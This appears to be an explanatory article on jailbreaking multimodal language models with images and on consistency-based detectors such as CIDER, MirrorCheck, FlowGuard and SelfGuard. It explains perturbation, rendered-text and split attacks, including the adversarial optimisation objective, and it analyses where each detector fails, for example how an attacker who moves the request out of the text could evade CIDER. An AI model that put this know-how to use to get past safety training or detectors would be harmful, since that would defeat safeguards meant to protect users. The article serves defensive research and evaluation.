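# Detecting jailbreaks by checking consistency between image and text in multimodal language models

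## How an image can get a multimodal model past its safety training

A multimodal language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input alongside text, and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer despite that training. Many jailbreaks use only text, but others use an image. The attacker may alter the image's pixels, write the forbidden request into it, or use it to supply the missing half of a question that looks innocent by itself. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed add-on detectors for such inputs that test whether the image and text fit together as they do in ordinary use. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how the image reaches the language model.

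### From pixels to words

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the converted picture and the user's text as a single sequence. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of building one. Developers take an existing image encoder and language model and train only the projector on captioned images, until the language model can produce the caption from the projected picture. They then train the parts together on questions and answers about images. Alibaba trains its open Qwen3-VL models in much the same way, at a larger scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a first stage that updates only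 the projector, on about 67 billion tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that such a model processes), before later stages train everything.

A few newer models have no separate encoder and feed patches of pixels almost raw into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. In Gemma's first 12 layers, the internal representation of an image is nearly the same whether the image comes with a matching caption, a wrong caption or no caption. The model has in effect learned its own encoder, so the three-part picture is still a fair guide.

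The lists of numbers are embeddings. An embedding represents the content of a text or an image, and a good encoder places similar contents close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers (3,840 in Gemma-4 12B), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the caption "a dog on a beach" has the embedding (3, 4), a photograph of a dog on a beach has (4, 3), and a photograph of a tax form has (4, −3). Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

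$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

All three embeddings have length 5, so the caption and the dog photograph score (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and the caption and the tax form score (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. An embedding of (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction from the caption's, would score −1. The score doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so the dog photograph would still score 0.96 if its embedding were (8, 6).

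Comparing a picture with a sentence in this way makes sense only if both have embeddings in one shared space. Many detectors get these embeddings from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption land near each other. Even so, image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) treats this gap as a central problem for multimodal models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can align the two sets of embeddings, because pictures and sentences carry different information, and that larger models will have the same problem. A raw similarity score between an image and a text therefore means little unless the detector has a baseline to compare it with.

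### Why refusal training carries over badly

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful written requests before they attach an image encoder to it. A projector then converts the encoder's output into embeddings for the language model, but the refusal training never covered embeddings of this kind. In a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, Yang and colleagues found that distances between image and text embeddings were more than 30 times those among text embeddings. Across a handful of open models, those with a wider gap tended to give a higher share of harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation alone proves little with so few models, but an experiment provides stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the gap while training LLaVA's projector, harmful answers fell by up to 16.3%, even though they used no safety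 data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten newer models for individual neurons that cause refusals. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, fewer than one in ten thousand neurons. Silencing these cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search. The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine, and silencing them had no systematic effect. Four of the ten models had handled images from the start of their training, so adding an image encoder late can't fully explain the difference between text and images.

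Models seem more likely to refuse a harmful request when the image contains it as text. Li and colleagues paired harmful images with one neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity in the picture. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for natural harmful images and from 62% to 100% for images that contained the harmful request as legible words. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 57.8% and 89.2%.

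Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). They attached a plain white image to requests that don't mention an image, in 22 settings (17 open models, some with their reasoning mode both on and off). The image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making refusal more likely in ten and less likely in seven. With the image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of harmless but risky-sounding requests, up from 40.0%, while one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%.

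Even an image that carried no information affected refusals. The two findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, most of which current models refuse whatever the image. Two thirds of the requests that Zhang and colleagues used are borderline, so a small shift in a model's refusal threshold is visible in the results. The text probably has the most influence on whether a model refuses, and the mere presence of an image then shifts the threshold by an amount and in a direction that vary from model to model. The older rule that adding an image weakens refusal holds for some models, but in others an image strengthens it.

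### Three kinds of attack

In a perturbation attack the text states the harmful request openly. The image is an ordinary photograph, or sometimes pure noise, whose pixels the attacker has adjusted by numerical optimisation so that the model becomes likely to comply. To a person the photograph may look unchanged. If q is the harmful query, a the answer the attacker wants, x the original image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel, the attacker looks for

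$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x':\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \log P(a\mid q,x')$$

that is, the altered image that makes the target answer as probable as possible. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a more general version, in which the attacker maximises the probability that the output contains any forbidden content. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, whose detector CIDER targets exactly this attack, print the objective with "argmin". Read literally, that would have the attacker search for the image that makes the wanted answer least likely. The minimum would be right for the negative logarithm, the form in which programmers usually write such a loss, and the surrounding text leaves no doubt about what they mean.

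Optimising an image directly against a model requires access to the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. An attacker without that access can optimise the image on an open model and hope it also works on the target, or estimate the target's gradients by querying it many times.

The optimisation may add less than the formula suggests. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested five perturbation attacks on six open models of that period. According to one of its two judges, the attacks drew harmful answers 37% to 42% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a blank image next to the same kind of request and 23% for the text alone. Results varied by model. On InstructBLIP, the blank image reached only 10.5% and the perturbations 27% to 47.5%, while on LLaVA-1.5 the blank image did about as well as most of the optimised ones. Still, some of the effect that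 the literature credits to perturbations may come from having any image at all, and a blank image contains no perturbation for a detector to find.

A rendered-text attack reverses the roles of image and text. The image holds the harmful request, as typed words or as a picture with a telling keyword beneath it, and the text is a bland instruction to act on whatever the image shows. FigStep, the best-known example, uses typed words only. A filter that reads only the user's text finds nothing wrong, but one that first extracts the words from the picture has a fair chance of catching the attack, and Xu and colleagues suggest this defense. Many current models refuse plain versions of the attack even without a filter, as the refusal rates above show.

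A split attack divides a harmful request between the image and the text. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs whose text and image each look benign and coherent, and which become harmful only in combination. For example, a photograph of a stranger's front door is harmless, and so is the question of how to open a door like this one without a key, but together they may be a request for help with a burglary. A text filter and an image filter working separately would find nothing to block.

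These families of attack overlap. Hades, one of the attacks tested by Weng and colleagues, combines rendered words, a generated harmful picture and a perturbation in a single image. But the distinction matters for what follows because the relation between image and text differs across the families. In the first family, the text is openly harmful and the image has, at least in theory, absorbed some of that harm. In rendered-text attacks, the text refers to the image and contains little else. In a split attack, the text and image can be consistent with each other.

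### What a plug-in detector can see

A plug-in detector is a separate check that runs before the model and doesn't change the model's weights. It computes a suspicion score from the user's image and text, compares the score with a threshold, and either passes the input on or blocks it, typically with a stock refusal.

Detection is most obviously useful to a firm that builds a product on another company's model and can reach it only through an API. Such a firm can't retrain the model to refuse more, because safety fine-tuning with a dataset such as VLGuard requires access to the weights. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines could retrain it, but may not want to repeat the process for every new release.

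Detectors differ in how much access they need to the model they protect. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses only CLIP embeddings of the image and text, without querying the model. FlowGuard, the detector of Yeon and colleagues, needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Some commercial interfaces expose only some of these probabilities, and Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard on GPT-4.1-mini with this partial access. Neither detector needs gradients, the model's internal activations or the finished answer. A firm can also run an output filter to check the answers.

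The text of a perturbation attack states the harmful request in plain words, so an ordinary text filter may already catch it. A useful test of a detector for these attacks therefore compares a system that has a text filter with the same system plus the detector. Testing against a model with no filter will overstate how much the detector helps.

### Measuring whether it works

Papers on these detectors report four measures, and the same detector can look excellent on one and mediocre on another. To see how the measures relate, suppose a detector gives every input a suspicion score of 1, 2 or 3 and blocks any input that scores 3. A tester first tries 100 attacks on the unprotected model to learn which ones succeed, then runs those attacks and 200 harmless inputs through the detector.

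| Input | Score 1 (passes) | Score 2 (passes) | Score 3 (blocked) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the unprotected model | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks that fail on the unprotected model | 5 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless inputs | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the detector also flagged inputs with a score of 2, it would flag 95% of the attacks and 25% of the harmless inputs.

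AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 200 = 20,000 such pairs. The attack scores higher in 17,450 of them and ties in 2,150, so the AUROC is (17,450 + 1,075)/20,000, or about 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a firm has to pick one threshold, and even a detector with a good AUROC may have no threshold that gives an acceptable mix of missed attacks and blocked customers.

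The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer, counting blocked inputs as failed attacks. It is 60% without the detector and 0% with it. The detector misses 20 attacks, but the model refuses or misunderstands all of them. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the detector and the model, whereas the detection rate measures only the detector. A detection rate of 80% and an original success rate of 60% imply only that the protected system's success rate is between 0% and 20%. It would be 12% if the misses were a random fifth of the attacks.

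Xu and colleagues report that CIDER detects 79.69% of perturbation attacks and cuts the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 60% to 0%. LLaVA-1.5 must therefore not have answered harmfully when CIDER missed an attack. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate fell from 57% to 9%. CIDER flags the same inputs whichever model it protects, so the difference between 0% and 9% comes from how the two models responded to the inputs it let through. A near-zero attack success rate on one model is thus weak evidence that the rate will be as low on another.

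The attack success rate also depends on which grader judges the answers. Weng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and a purpose-built classifier grade the same answers. For the rendered-text attack FigStep on LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 84% according to GPT-4 and 50.5% according to the classifier. They suspect that models often describe the harmful content of the picture without carrying out the request, which GPT-4 counts as harmful and the classifier may not. A low success rate can also reflect a model's weaknesses. In the same tests, InstructBLIP resisted FigStep fairly well, largely because it repeated the words in the image. MiniGPT-4 replied that, as a text-based model, it could not generate pictures.

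## What "consistency" between image and text can mean

Papers on these detectors use "consistency" to mean at least four different quantities. Two of them can lead to opposite verdicts on the same input, and none measures harm directly. Whether a detector catches an attack depends on which quantity it computes and how that quantity is related to harm.

### Four quantities

Let x be the image, q the user's text, and E_I and E_T the encoders that turn each into an embedding. The obvious candidate for consistency is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, s(x, q) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(q)). Xu and colleagues found this too crude to use directly. For a given harmful query, altered images almost always scored closer than clean photographs did, but the scores varied so much between queries that no single cut-off separated the two groups. CIDER therefore passes the image through a denoiser D, a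 program that removes fine noise from pictures, and measures how far the similarity falls:

$$\Delta(x,q)=s(x,q)-s(D(x),q)$$

A large fall is the warning sign. This quantity can be called the cleaning shift.

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, compare the image with another image. The protected model M turns the input image and a prompt p into text, an image generator G draws a new picture from that text, and the detector compares the two pictures:

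$$r(x,p)=\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_I(G(M(x,p)))\big)$$

Here a low value is the warning sign. The text is a caption if the prompt is empty, or the model's answer if the prompt is the user's question. The choice of prompt matters a great deal. Fares and colleagues avoid comparing the picture directly with the text because they doubt that models of this kind handle verbs and spatial relations well enough. Comparing two pictures also avoids the modality gap.

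FlowGuard works with the model's predictions instead of embeddings. It obtains the probabilities of the first token of the answer under three conditions: from the text alone (P_t), from the image with a neutral request such as "Describe this image" (P_v), and from the image and text together (P_tv). Yeon and colleagues summarise how the three relate in four numbers:

$$\phi=\Big(D_{KL}(P_{tv}\|P_t),\ \ D_{KL}(P_{tv}\|P_v),\ \ 1-JSD(P_t\|P_v),\ \ \tfrac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_{tv})\Big)$$

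The two D_KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) terms measure how poorly the text-only and image-only predictions approximate the joint one. The JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) term measures agreement between the text-only and image-only predictions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no tokens in common. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, so the last number is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with one. FlowGuard learns which combinations of the four numbers are usual for harmless inputs and flags the unusual ones, without assuming that high or low values are dangerous in themselves.

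The last quantity is a learned score. SelfGuard contains a small classifier C that takes both embeddings and estimates the probability that the image and text don't belong together:

$$m(x,q)=C\big(E_I(x),E_T(q)\big)$$

Jing and colleagues train the mismatch scorer on harmless image-question pairs and on altered copies of them. They alter a pair by using a question from another pair, replacing a key noun in the question, or covering the important part of the image. A high mismatch score signals a possible jailbreak. SelfGuard adds separate scores for harmful concepts and manipulative formatting.

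### Opposite warning signs

An example with invented embeddings shows the conflict. Suppose a harmful query has the embedding (3, 4) and an attacker's altered photograph has (4, 3), which the denoiser changes to (24, 7). The photograph's similarity to the query falls from 0.96 to (3×24 + 4×7)/(5×25) = 0.80, a cleaning shift of 0.16. An ordinary holiday photograph has the embedding (4, −3), which denoising barely changes, so its similarity to the query stays at 0 and its shift is 0. With a threshold of 0.1, CIDER would block the altered photograph and pass the holiday one.

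A crude approximation of the mismatch score is (1 − s)/2, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for opposite embeddings. The altered photograph scores 0.02 and the holiday photograph scores 0.5. This reverses CIDER's verdicts, because the high similarity that led CIDER to flag the altered photograph now lowers its mismatch score. SelfGuard's actual classifier is more flexible than this formula, but its training pushes it towards the same ordering.

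Both detectors could still work, but on different attacks. The cleaning shift detects closeness between image and text that disappears when the fine noise is removed, which suggests that the closeness didn't come from the visible scene. The mismatch score responds when the scene and the question have different subjects. Because the two measure different kinds of consistency, evidence that one works isn't evidence that the other does.

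Experiments give some reason to worry that image attacks succeed more often when the image and text are close. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that rendered-text attacks succeeded more often at font sizes where the image's embedding was closer to that of the same words as plain text. The correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) found that reassigning generated scenes so that they no longer related to their harmful queries lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 percentage points, but had no clear effect on other models.

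### Five test cases

The table applies all four quantities to the same five inputs. The harmful question asks how to break into a house through its front door, and the matching photograph shows a front door. The verdicts are inferred from the definitions, not measured, and a real detector could give a different result for any of them.

| Input | Harmful? | Cleaning shift | Regeneration from a caption | Three predictions | Mismatch score |
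|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo, tax question | No | Pass | Pass | Leans towards flag | Flag |
| Unaltered door photo, break-in question | Yes | Pass | Pass | Leans towards flag | Pass |
| Altered door photo, break-in question | Yes | Flag | Unclear | Flag | Pass |
| Typed harmful instructions, neutral prompt | Yes | Pass | Probably pass | Flag | Probably pass |
| Blank image, break-in question | Yes | Pass | Pass | Leans towards flag | Flag |

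The cleaning shift should single out the altered photograph, because only that image is closer to the query because of something a denoiser would remove. The unaltered door photo is also close to the query, but it still shows a door after denoising. With typed instructions, the user's text is only a neutral prompt, so CIDER has no harmful query to compare the image with. CIDER is meant to detect tampering and leaves harmful questions to other safeguards, so Xu and colleagues intend it to pass the unaltered door and the blank image. They set the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass when paired with harmful queries.

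Comparing an image with one regenerated from its caption passes nearly everything, since a correct caption of a cat, a door or a blank page should produce another image of the same thing. The typed instructions should also pass if the caption mentions a page of text, even if the generator garbles the words. It is unclear whether the altered photograph would pass, because the perturbation may also spoil the caption.

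The results change if the generator draws from the model's answer instead. An answer about tax would produce a picture of paperwork, so the detector would flag the harmless cat photo. With the break-in question, the detector could make a worse error by flagging a refusal and passing a harmful answer. A refusal describes nothing visible, so a picture drawn from it is unlikely to resemble the door, while a harmful answer that mentions doors and locks may well produce a similar picture. A firm using this method on questions would do better to request a separate caption.

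How the three predictions compare depends on whether the text or the image determines how the answer begins. The answer to the tax question should start in much the same way with or without the cat, and so should a refusal of the break-in question, whether the image shows a door or nothing. Yeon and colleagues describe this text-led pattern as a sign of a text jailbreak, and their illustration also uses a cat photo. This pattern should look unusual beside ordinary questions about pictures, which mostly need the picture for an answer, but how unusual depends on the harmless examples that FlowGuard learned from. If the altered photograph turns a refusal into compliance, the image is determining how the answer begins, and the joint prediction moves away from the text-only one.

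Instructions typed in an image also produce an image-led pattern. Yeon and colleagues give the example of a picture of the word "BOMB" with a request to read the text. A photographed shopping list with the same request should produce much the same pattern, because in both cases the request contains almost no information and the image supplies the answer. The two cases could be told apart only if the content of the words in the image affected the first token differently.

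The mismatch score should flag the cat photo with the tax question because it resembles a pair made by borrowing a question from another pair. It may also flag a blank image, which resembles a picture with its important part covered. It is less likely to flag the door photo with the break-in question, because the two belong together and slight pixel changes don't alter what the photo shows. A prompt to follow the instructions in the image also matches an image of instructions, although the classifier may have seen few such pairs.

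Jing and colleagues made 218 harmless pairs whose image and text were only loosely related, and the full SelfGuard detector flagged eight of them (3.67%). The full detector is therefore more tolerant of mismatch than the table's last column suggests, presumably because its other two scores stay low for such inputs. However, loosely related pairs are an easier test than unrelated ones, such as a cat image with a tax question.

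### From inconsistency to harm

A cat photo paired with a tax question is inconsistent in the everyday sense but harmless. An unaltered photo of a door paired with a question about how to break in is consistent but harmful, and split attacks can be too. Inconsistency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, so each detector needs a further assumption to connect what it measures to harm.

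CIDER relies on the premise that optimising an image for a jailbreak puts content resembling the harmful query into the pixels, and that denoising removes more of this content than it would from a clean image. The premise is usefully narrow, because anyone can test it by denoising altered and clean images and comparing how much their similarity to the query changes. It doesn't cover attacks that leave the pixels unchanged, and Xu and colleagues say that CIDER's effectiveness against other kinds of jailbreak is uncertain. CIDER also requires the user's text to state the harmful query.

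MirrorCheck's premise is that an attack makes the model's text depart from what the image shows. Fares and colleagues call this departure the attack's primary objective, which is true for the attackers they have in mind, who want a wrong caption or classification. A jailbreak attacker wants a harmful answer and doesn't need the model to misidentify anything in the image. The perturbation may spoil the caption as a side effect, but this has to be tested for each attack. Of the four premises, this one seems the least secure when applied to jailbreaks.

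FlowGuard depends on the broader claim that harmless images and texts should lead to compatible predictions that become more certain when the model has both, and that an attack should visibly disturb this pattern in the first token. Agreement between the text-only and image-only predictions isn't enough to support this claim. On VLSU, a benchmark that Yeon and colleagues use for inputs that become harmful only in combination, treating low agreement as suspicious gives an AUROC of about 0.32, which is worse than guessing.

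Yeon and colleagues accept that each of the four numbers is ambiguous by itself, and that agreement can be high both in harmless inputs and in attacks where the image and text complement each other. The premise must therefore be about the four numbers combined. That makes it harder to assess by thinking through cases, so the case for FlowGuard has to rest mainly on its measured results.

SelfGuard's mismatch score works only if harmless pairs usually match and real attacks differ from them in roughly the same way as deliberately mismatched harmless pairs. Jing and colleagues describe the inconsistency they want to detect as harmless visual and textual cues that together change whether the input is safe. But the classifier learns from the mismatched pairs whether the picture and the question have the same subject. A picture of a door and a question about opening it have the same subject, and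 the danger comes from that connection.

The results are weaker on SIUO, where this gap should matter most. In this benchmark, a safe image and a safe text combine into an unsafe request. The full SelfGuard detector had an AUROC of 0.854 on it, compared with 0.963 to 0.986 on five other sets of attacks in the same round of tests. That is still far better than guessing, and better than the best rival detector's 0.657. Some part of SelfGuard evidently responds to these inputs, but the AUROC is for the combined score, so it can't show that the mismatch score is responsible.

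## Similarity before and after denoising: CIDER

Researchers usually compare newer detectors of this kind with CIDER, the Cross-modality Information Detector. Xu and colleagues released it in July 2024 and tested it on five models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V. The attack success rates they reported therefore describe models several generations old. The detection rates are less dated because CIDER detects attacks without using the model it protects. They would become outdated mainly if attackers changed how they alter images.

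CIDER targets only perturbation attacks. It assumes that optimisation writes some of the harmful query's content into the pixels. If so, the altered image should be more similar to the query than an ordinary photograph is, and denoising should remove some of that similarity. An ordinary photograph has no such content, so its similarity should barely change. The evidence for the later steps of this argument is reasonable, but the evidence for the initial assumption is weak.

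### The pilot experiment

Xu and colleagues began with a small experiment, pairing each of 40 harmful queries with five altered images and five clean photographs from ImageNet. This gave 200 altered pairs and 200 clean ones. The queries came from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They took the embeddings from LLaVA-1.5 and used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is a network that learns to produce pictures by removing noise a little at a time. Given a finished picture, it smooths away fine detail that looks like noise.

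As mentioned earlier, the altered image in these pairs was almost always closer to a given query than the unaltered one, but raw similarity couldn't separate the two groups.

Xu and colleagues then denoised each image for 350 steps and measured its similarity to the queries every 50 steps. Similarity fell for the altered images during denoising and changed less for the clean photographs. The size of this drop separated the two groups better than the raw similarity did, because subtracting one score from another for the same query cancels most of the difference between queries.

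When Xu and colleagues gave the model denoised versions of the altered images together with the harmful queries, a significant number still worked as jailbreaks. They later tried a gentler variant of CIDER that passes on the denoised version of a flagged image instead of refusing. This variant hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks, but it lost much of the protection. CIDER therefore uses denoising only to measure the change in similarity, and has to block whatever it flags. These results also suggest that the similarity CIDER tracks and the property that breaks the model's refusal are at least partly different, since denoising reduces the similarity more reliably than it reduces that property.

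### Does the image contain the query?

Xu and colleagues conclude from the higher similarity that altered images carry harmful information from the queries. This can't be literally true of the images in their pilot, because the attack that produced them never used the queries.

The attack comes from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and searched for one image that makes a model likely to produce all of them:

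$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{66}-\log P(y_i\mid x')$$

Here each y is one of the sentences. The formula doesn't include a user's query. The attacker adds a harmful request, which can be of any kind, only after optimising the image. One such image made MiniGPT-4 much more likely to explain how to murder a spouse, although it had not been optimised for that. Qi and colleagues compare the process to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising its input rather than its weights. In their account, the image puts the model into a generally compliant, harmful mode. This mechanism differs from the one Xu and colleagues describe, and it gives no particular reason for the image to resemble a query about, say, making a poison.

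The higher similarity still needs an explanation. Hateful sentences and HarmBench queries may have enough in common that the image becomes more similar to harmful text in general. Or the optimisation may push an image's embedding towards text of every kind, since the attack makes the image behave like a prompt. Some of the gap could also come from the base pictures. When Qi and colleagues limit how far the pixels may change, they start from a photograph of a panda, whereas the clean images in the pilot were unrelated ImageNet photographs. This difference can't explain the fall in similarity after denoising, though, unless denoising damages the panda more than the other photographs.

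Two simple controls would help decide between these explanations. Pairing the altered images with harmless questions would show whether the images are closer to harmful text in particular or to all text. Comparing each altered image with its unaltered original would remove the effect of the base picture. The pilot used only harmful queries and unrelated photographs, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

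The answer affects what CIDER can detect. If optimisation moves an image closer to all text, CIDER detects optimised noise and uses the user's text only as a reference point. It might then flag an altered image even when the accompanying question is innocent. If the image instead carries something specific to harmful requests, CIDER needs such a request in the text, and an attacker who moves the request elsewhere would evade detection.

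A second attack fits the original argument better. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024), Niu, Ren and colleagues optimise an image called ImgJP on 25 harmful queries, each with a target answer, so query content does enter the process. The image also works on 300 queries outside that set. CIDER detects ImgJP more often than it detects the attack by Qi and colleagues (93.87% against about 80%), as one would expect if the query's content leaves a trace in the image.

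That difference could also come simply from the amount of noise. A denoiser has more to remove from an image with heavier noise, whatever the noise encodes. In its basic form, ImgJP doesn't have to resemble any existing photograph, so the attacker can change the pixels as much as the attack requires. Niu and colleagues also have a version, deltaJP, that limits how much a given photograph can change.

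### The algorithm

In use, CIDER handles each input in four steps.

1. It computes embeddings of the user's text and the original image, and the cosine similarity between them.
2. It denoises the image for up to 350 steps and computes the similarity again after every 50, which gives seven further values.
3. If any of the seven is lower than the original similarity by more than a threshold τ, it blocks the input and returns a stock refusal.
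4. Otherwise it passes the text and the original image to the model. The model never receives the denoised version.

With D_k(x) for the image after k denoising steps, CIDER blocks the input when

$$s(x,q)-\min_{k\in\{50,100,\dots,350\}} s(D_k(x),q)>\tau$$

Checking at seven points probably helps because images need different amounts of denoising. A light pass may leave most of the perturbation in place, and a heavy one may start to change the scene.

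The similarities in the following table are invented. Query A and query B are two harmful requests, and τ is 0.010.

| Input | Original | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | Largest fall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, clean photo | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.006 | Pass |
| Query A, altered photo | 0.201 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.027 | Block |
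| Query B, clean photo | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.006 | Pass |
| Query B, altered photo | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.029 | Block |

Within each query, the altered photo starts out closer to the text than the clean one. But the clean photo with query B scores 0.215 and the altered photo with query A scores 0.201, so a cut-off on raw similarity that blocked this altered photo would also block the clean one. The drop in similarity during denoising separates the altered photos from the clean ones. Both altered photos have lost 0.012 by step 100, enough to cross the threshold, and neither clean photo ever loses more than 0.006.

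### How the threshold is set

Xu and colleagues choose τ so that 95% of clean images pass. They settled on 95% after trying passing rates from 80% to 100% in one-point steps and plotting how many altered and clean pairs each would flag. The threshold therefore depends on the accepted false-positive rate and is not a constant fixed in the software. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who worked from the released code, likewise report in *Blind, Not Weak* that it sets τ at a percentile of the shifts it measures on clean images.

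The problem is that every clean image was paired with a harmful query, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon next to an unrelated ImageNet photograph, whereas real users mostly ask about the image. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a tabby cat and asks which breed it is. The similarity starts high because the text and picture are about the same thing, so it has more room to fall than the similarity between a harmful query and an unrelated photo. It also depends on visible details such as the pattern of the fur. Denoising may blur those details and lower the similarity by 0.015, which would be enough to get the input blocked in the example above.

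The 5% false positive rate therefore applies to an unusual kind of input, a harmless image with a harmful request. The rate may not be similar for harmless images with harmless questions, and the drop of roughly 30% that Xu and colleagues report in general-task scores is hard to reconcile with blocking only 5% of ordinary inputs. A firm that wanted to use CIDER would do better to run it on a sample of its own ordinary traffic and use that sample to compute the percentile that sets the threshold. The threshold would probably be higher, so CIDER would catch fewer attacks, and a prospective user most needs to know how many fewer.

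The rule is also slightly ambiguous. The formula for the passing rate uses a single denoised version of each clean image, but in operation CIDER blocks an image if any of seven versions crosses the threshold. If 5% of clean pairs crossed it at each checkpoint, and always different pairs, 35% would be blocked. The seven similarities for one image surely move together, so the true excess over 5% would be much smaller. Recalibrating the detector using the percentile of each pair's largest drop in similarity would avoid the problem.

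The sample used to set the threshold also looks small. Xu and colleagues appear to have used the pilot's 200 clean pairs, in which case 5% is only ten pairs. The set has only five photographs, so all ten pairs could involve the same one.

### Which text encoder?

CIDER needs a text embedding that it can compare with an image embedding. Xu and colleagues say that they use the image and text encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but LLaVA-1.5 has no text encoder like CLIP's. Its image encoder is the image half of a CLIP model, and the user's words go straight into the language model. The phrase could mean that CIDER uses the matching text half of CLIP, or that it compares the image embeddings after LLaVA's projector with the language model's own word embeddings.

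Zhang, Wang and colleagues favour CLIP. They report that CIDER's released code takes its embeddings from the target model's encoder, identify LLaVA's encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14-336, and use that model directly in their own implementation. But they also disclose that their first implementation computed CIDER's scores in the wrong CLIP embedding space. They have since corrected the code, but their published CIDER scores predate the correction, and they warn against treating those scores as evidence about the original method. CIDER therefore more likely uses CLIP's text encoder, though this is not certain.

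The choice matters because CLIP's shared space suits this kind of comparison, while LLaVA's projector has a different purpose. Similarities in the two spaces would therefore differ in scale and perhaps in meaning, and a threshold set in one would be useless in the other. CLIP's text encoder also reads at most 77 tokens, so if CIDER uses it, a long message would be cut off after the first few sentences, possibly before the harmful part.

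### Detection results

The main test combined 160 HarmBench queries with images from Qi and colleagues, for a stated total of 800 pairs. Xu and colleagues repeated it with 200 random queries from RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful questions compiled from five earlier datasets, and ran a third test with ImgJP. The arrows in the table go from the attack success rate without CIDER to the rate with it.

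| Test | Detection rate | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench queries | 79.69% | 60% → 0% | 57% → 9.22% | low → 2.34% | low → 1.09% |
| RedTeam-2K queries | 81.37% | 29.87% → 1.87% | 43.75% → 15.63% | 24.13% → 4.37% | 10.62% → 2.37% |
| ImgJP attack | 93.87% | 61% → 3.5% | 52.5% → 4% | 4% → 1.5% | 6.5% → 0% |

In the HarmBench test, CIDER also detected more attacks than its rival JailGuard did on every model except GPT-4V.

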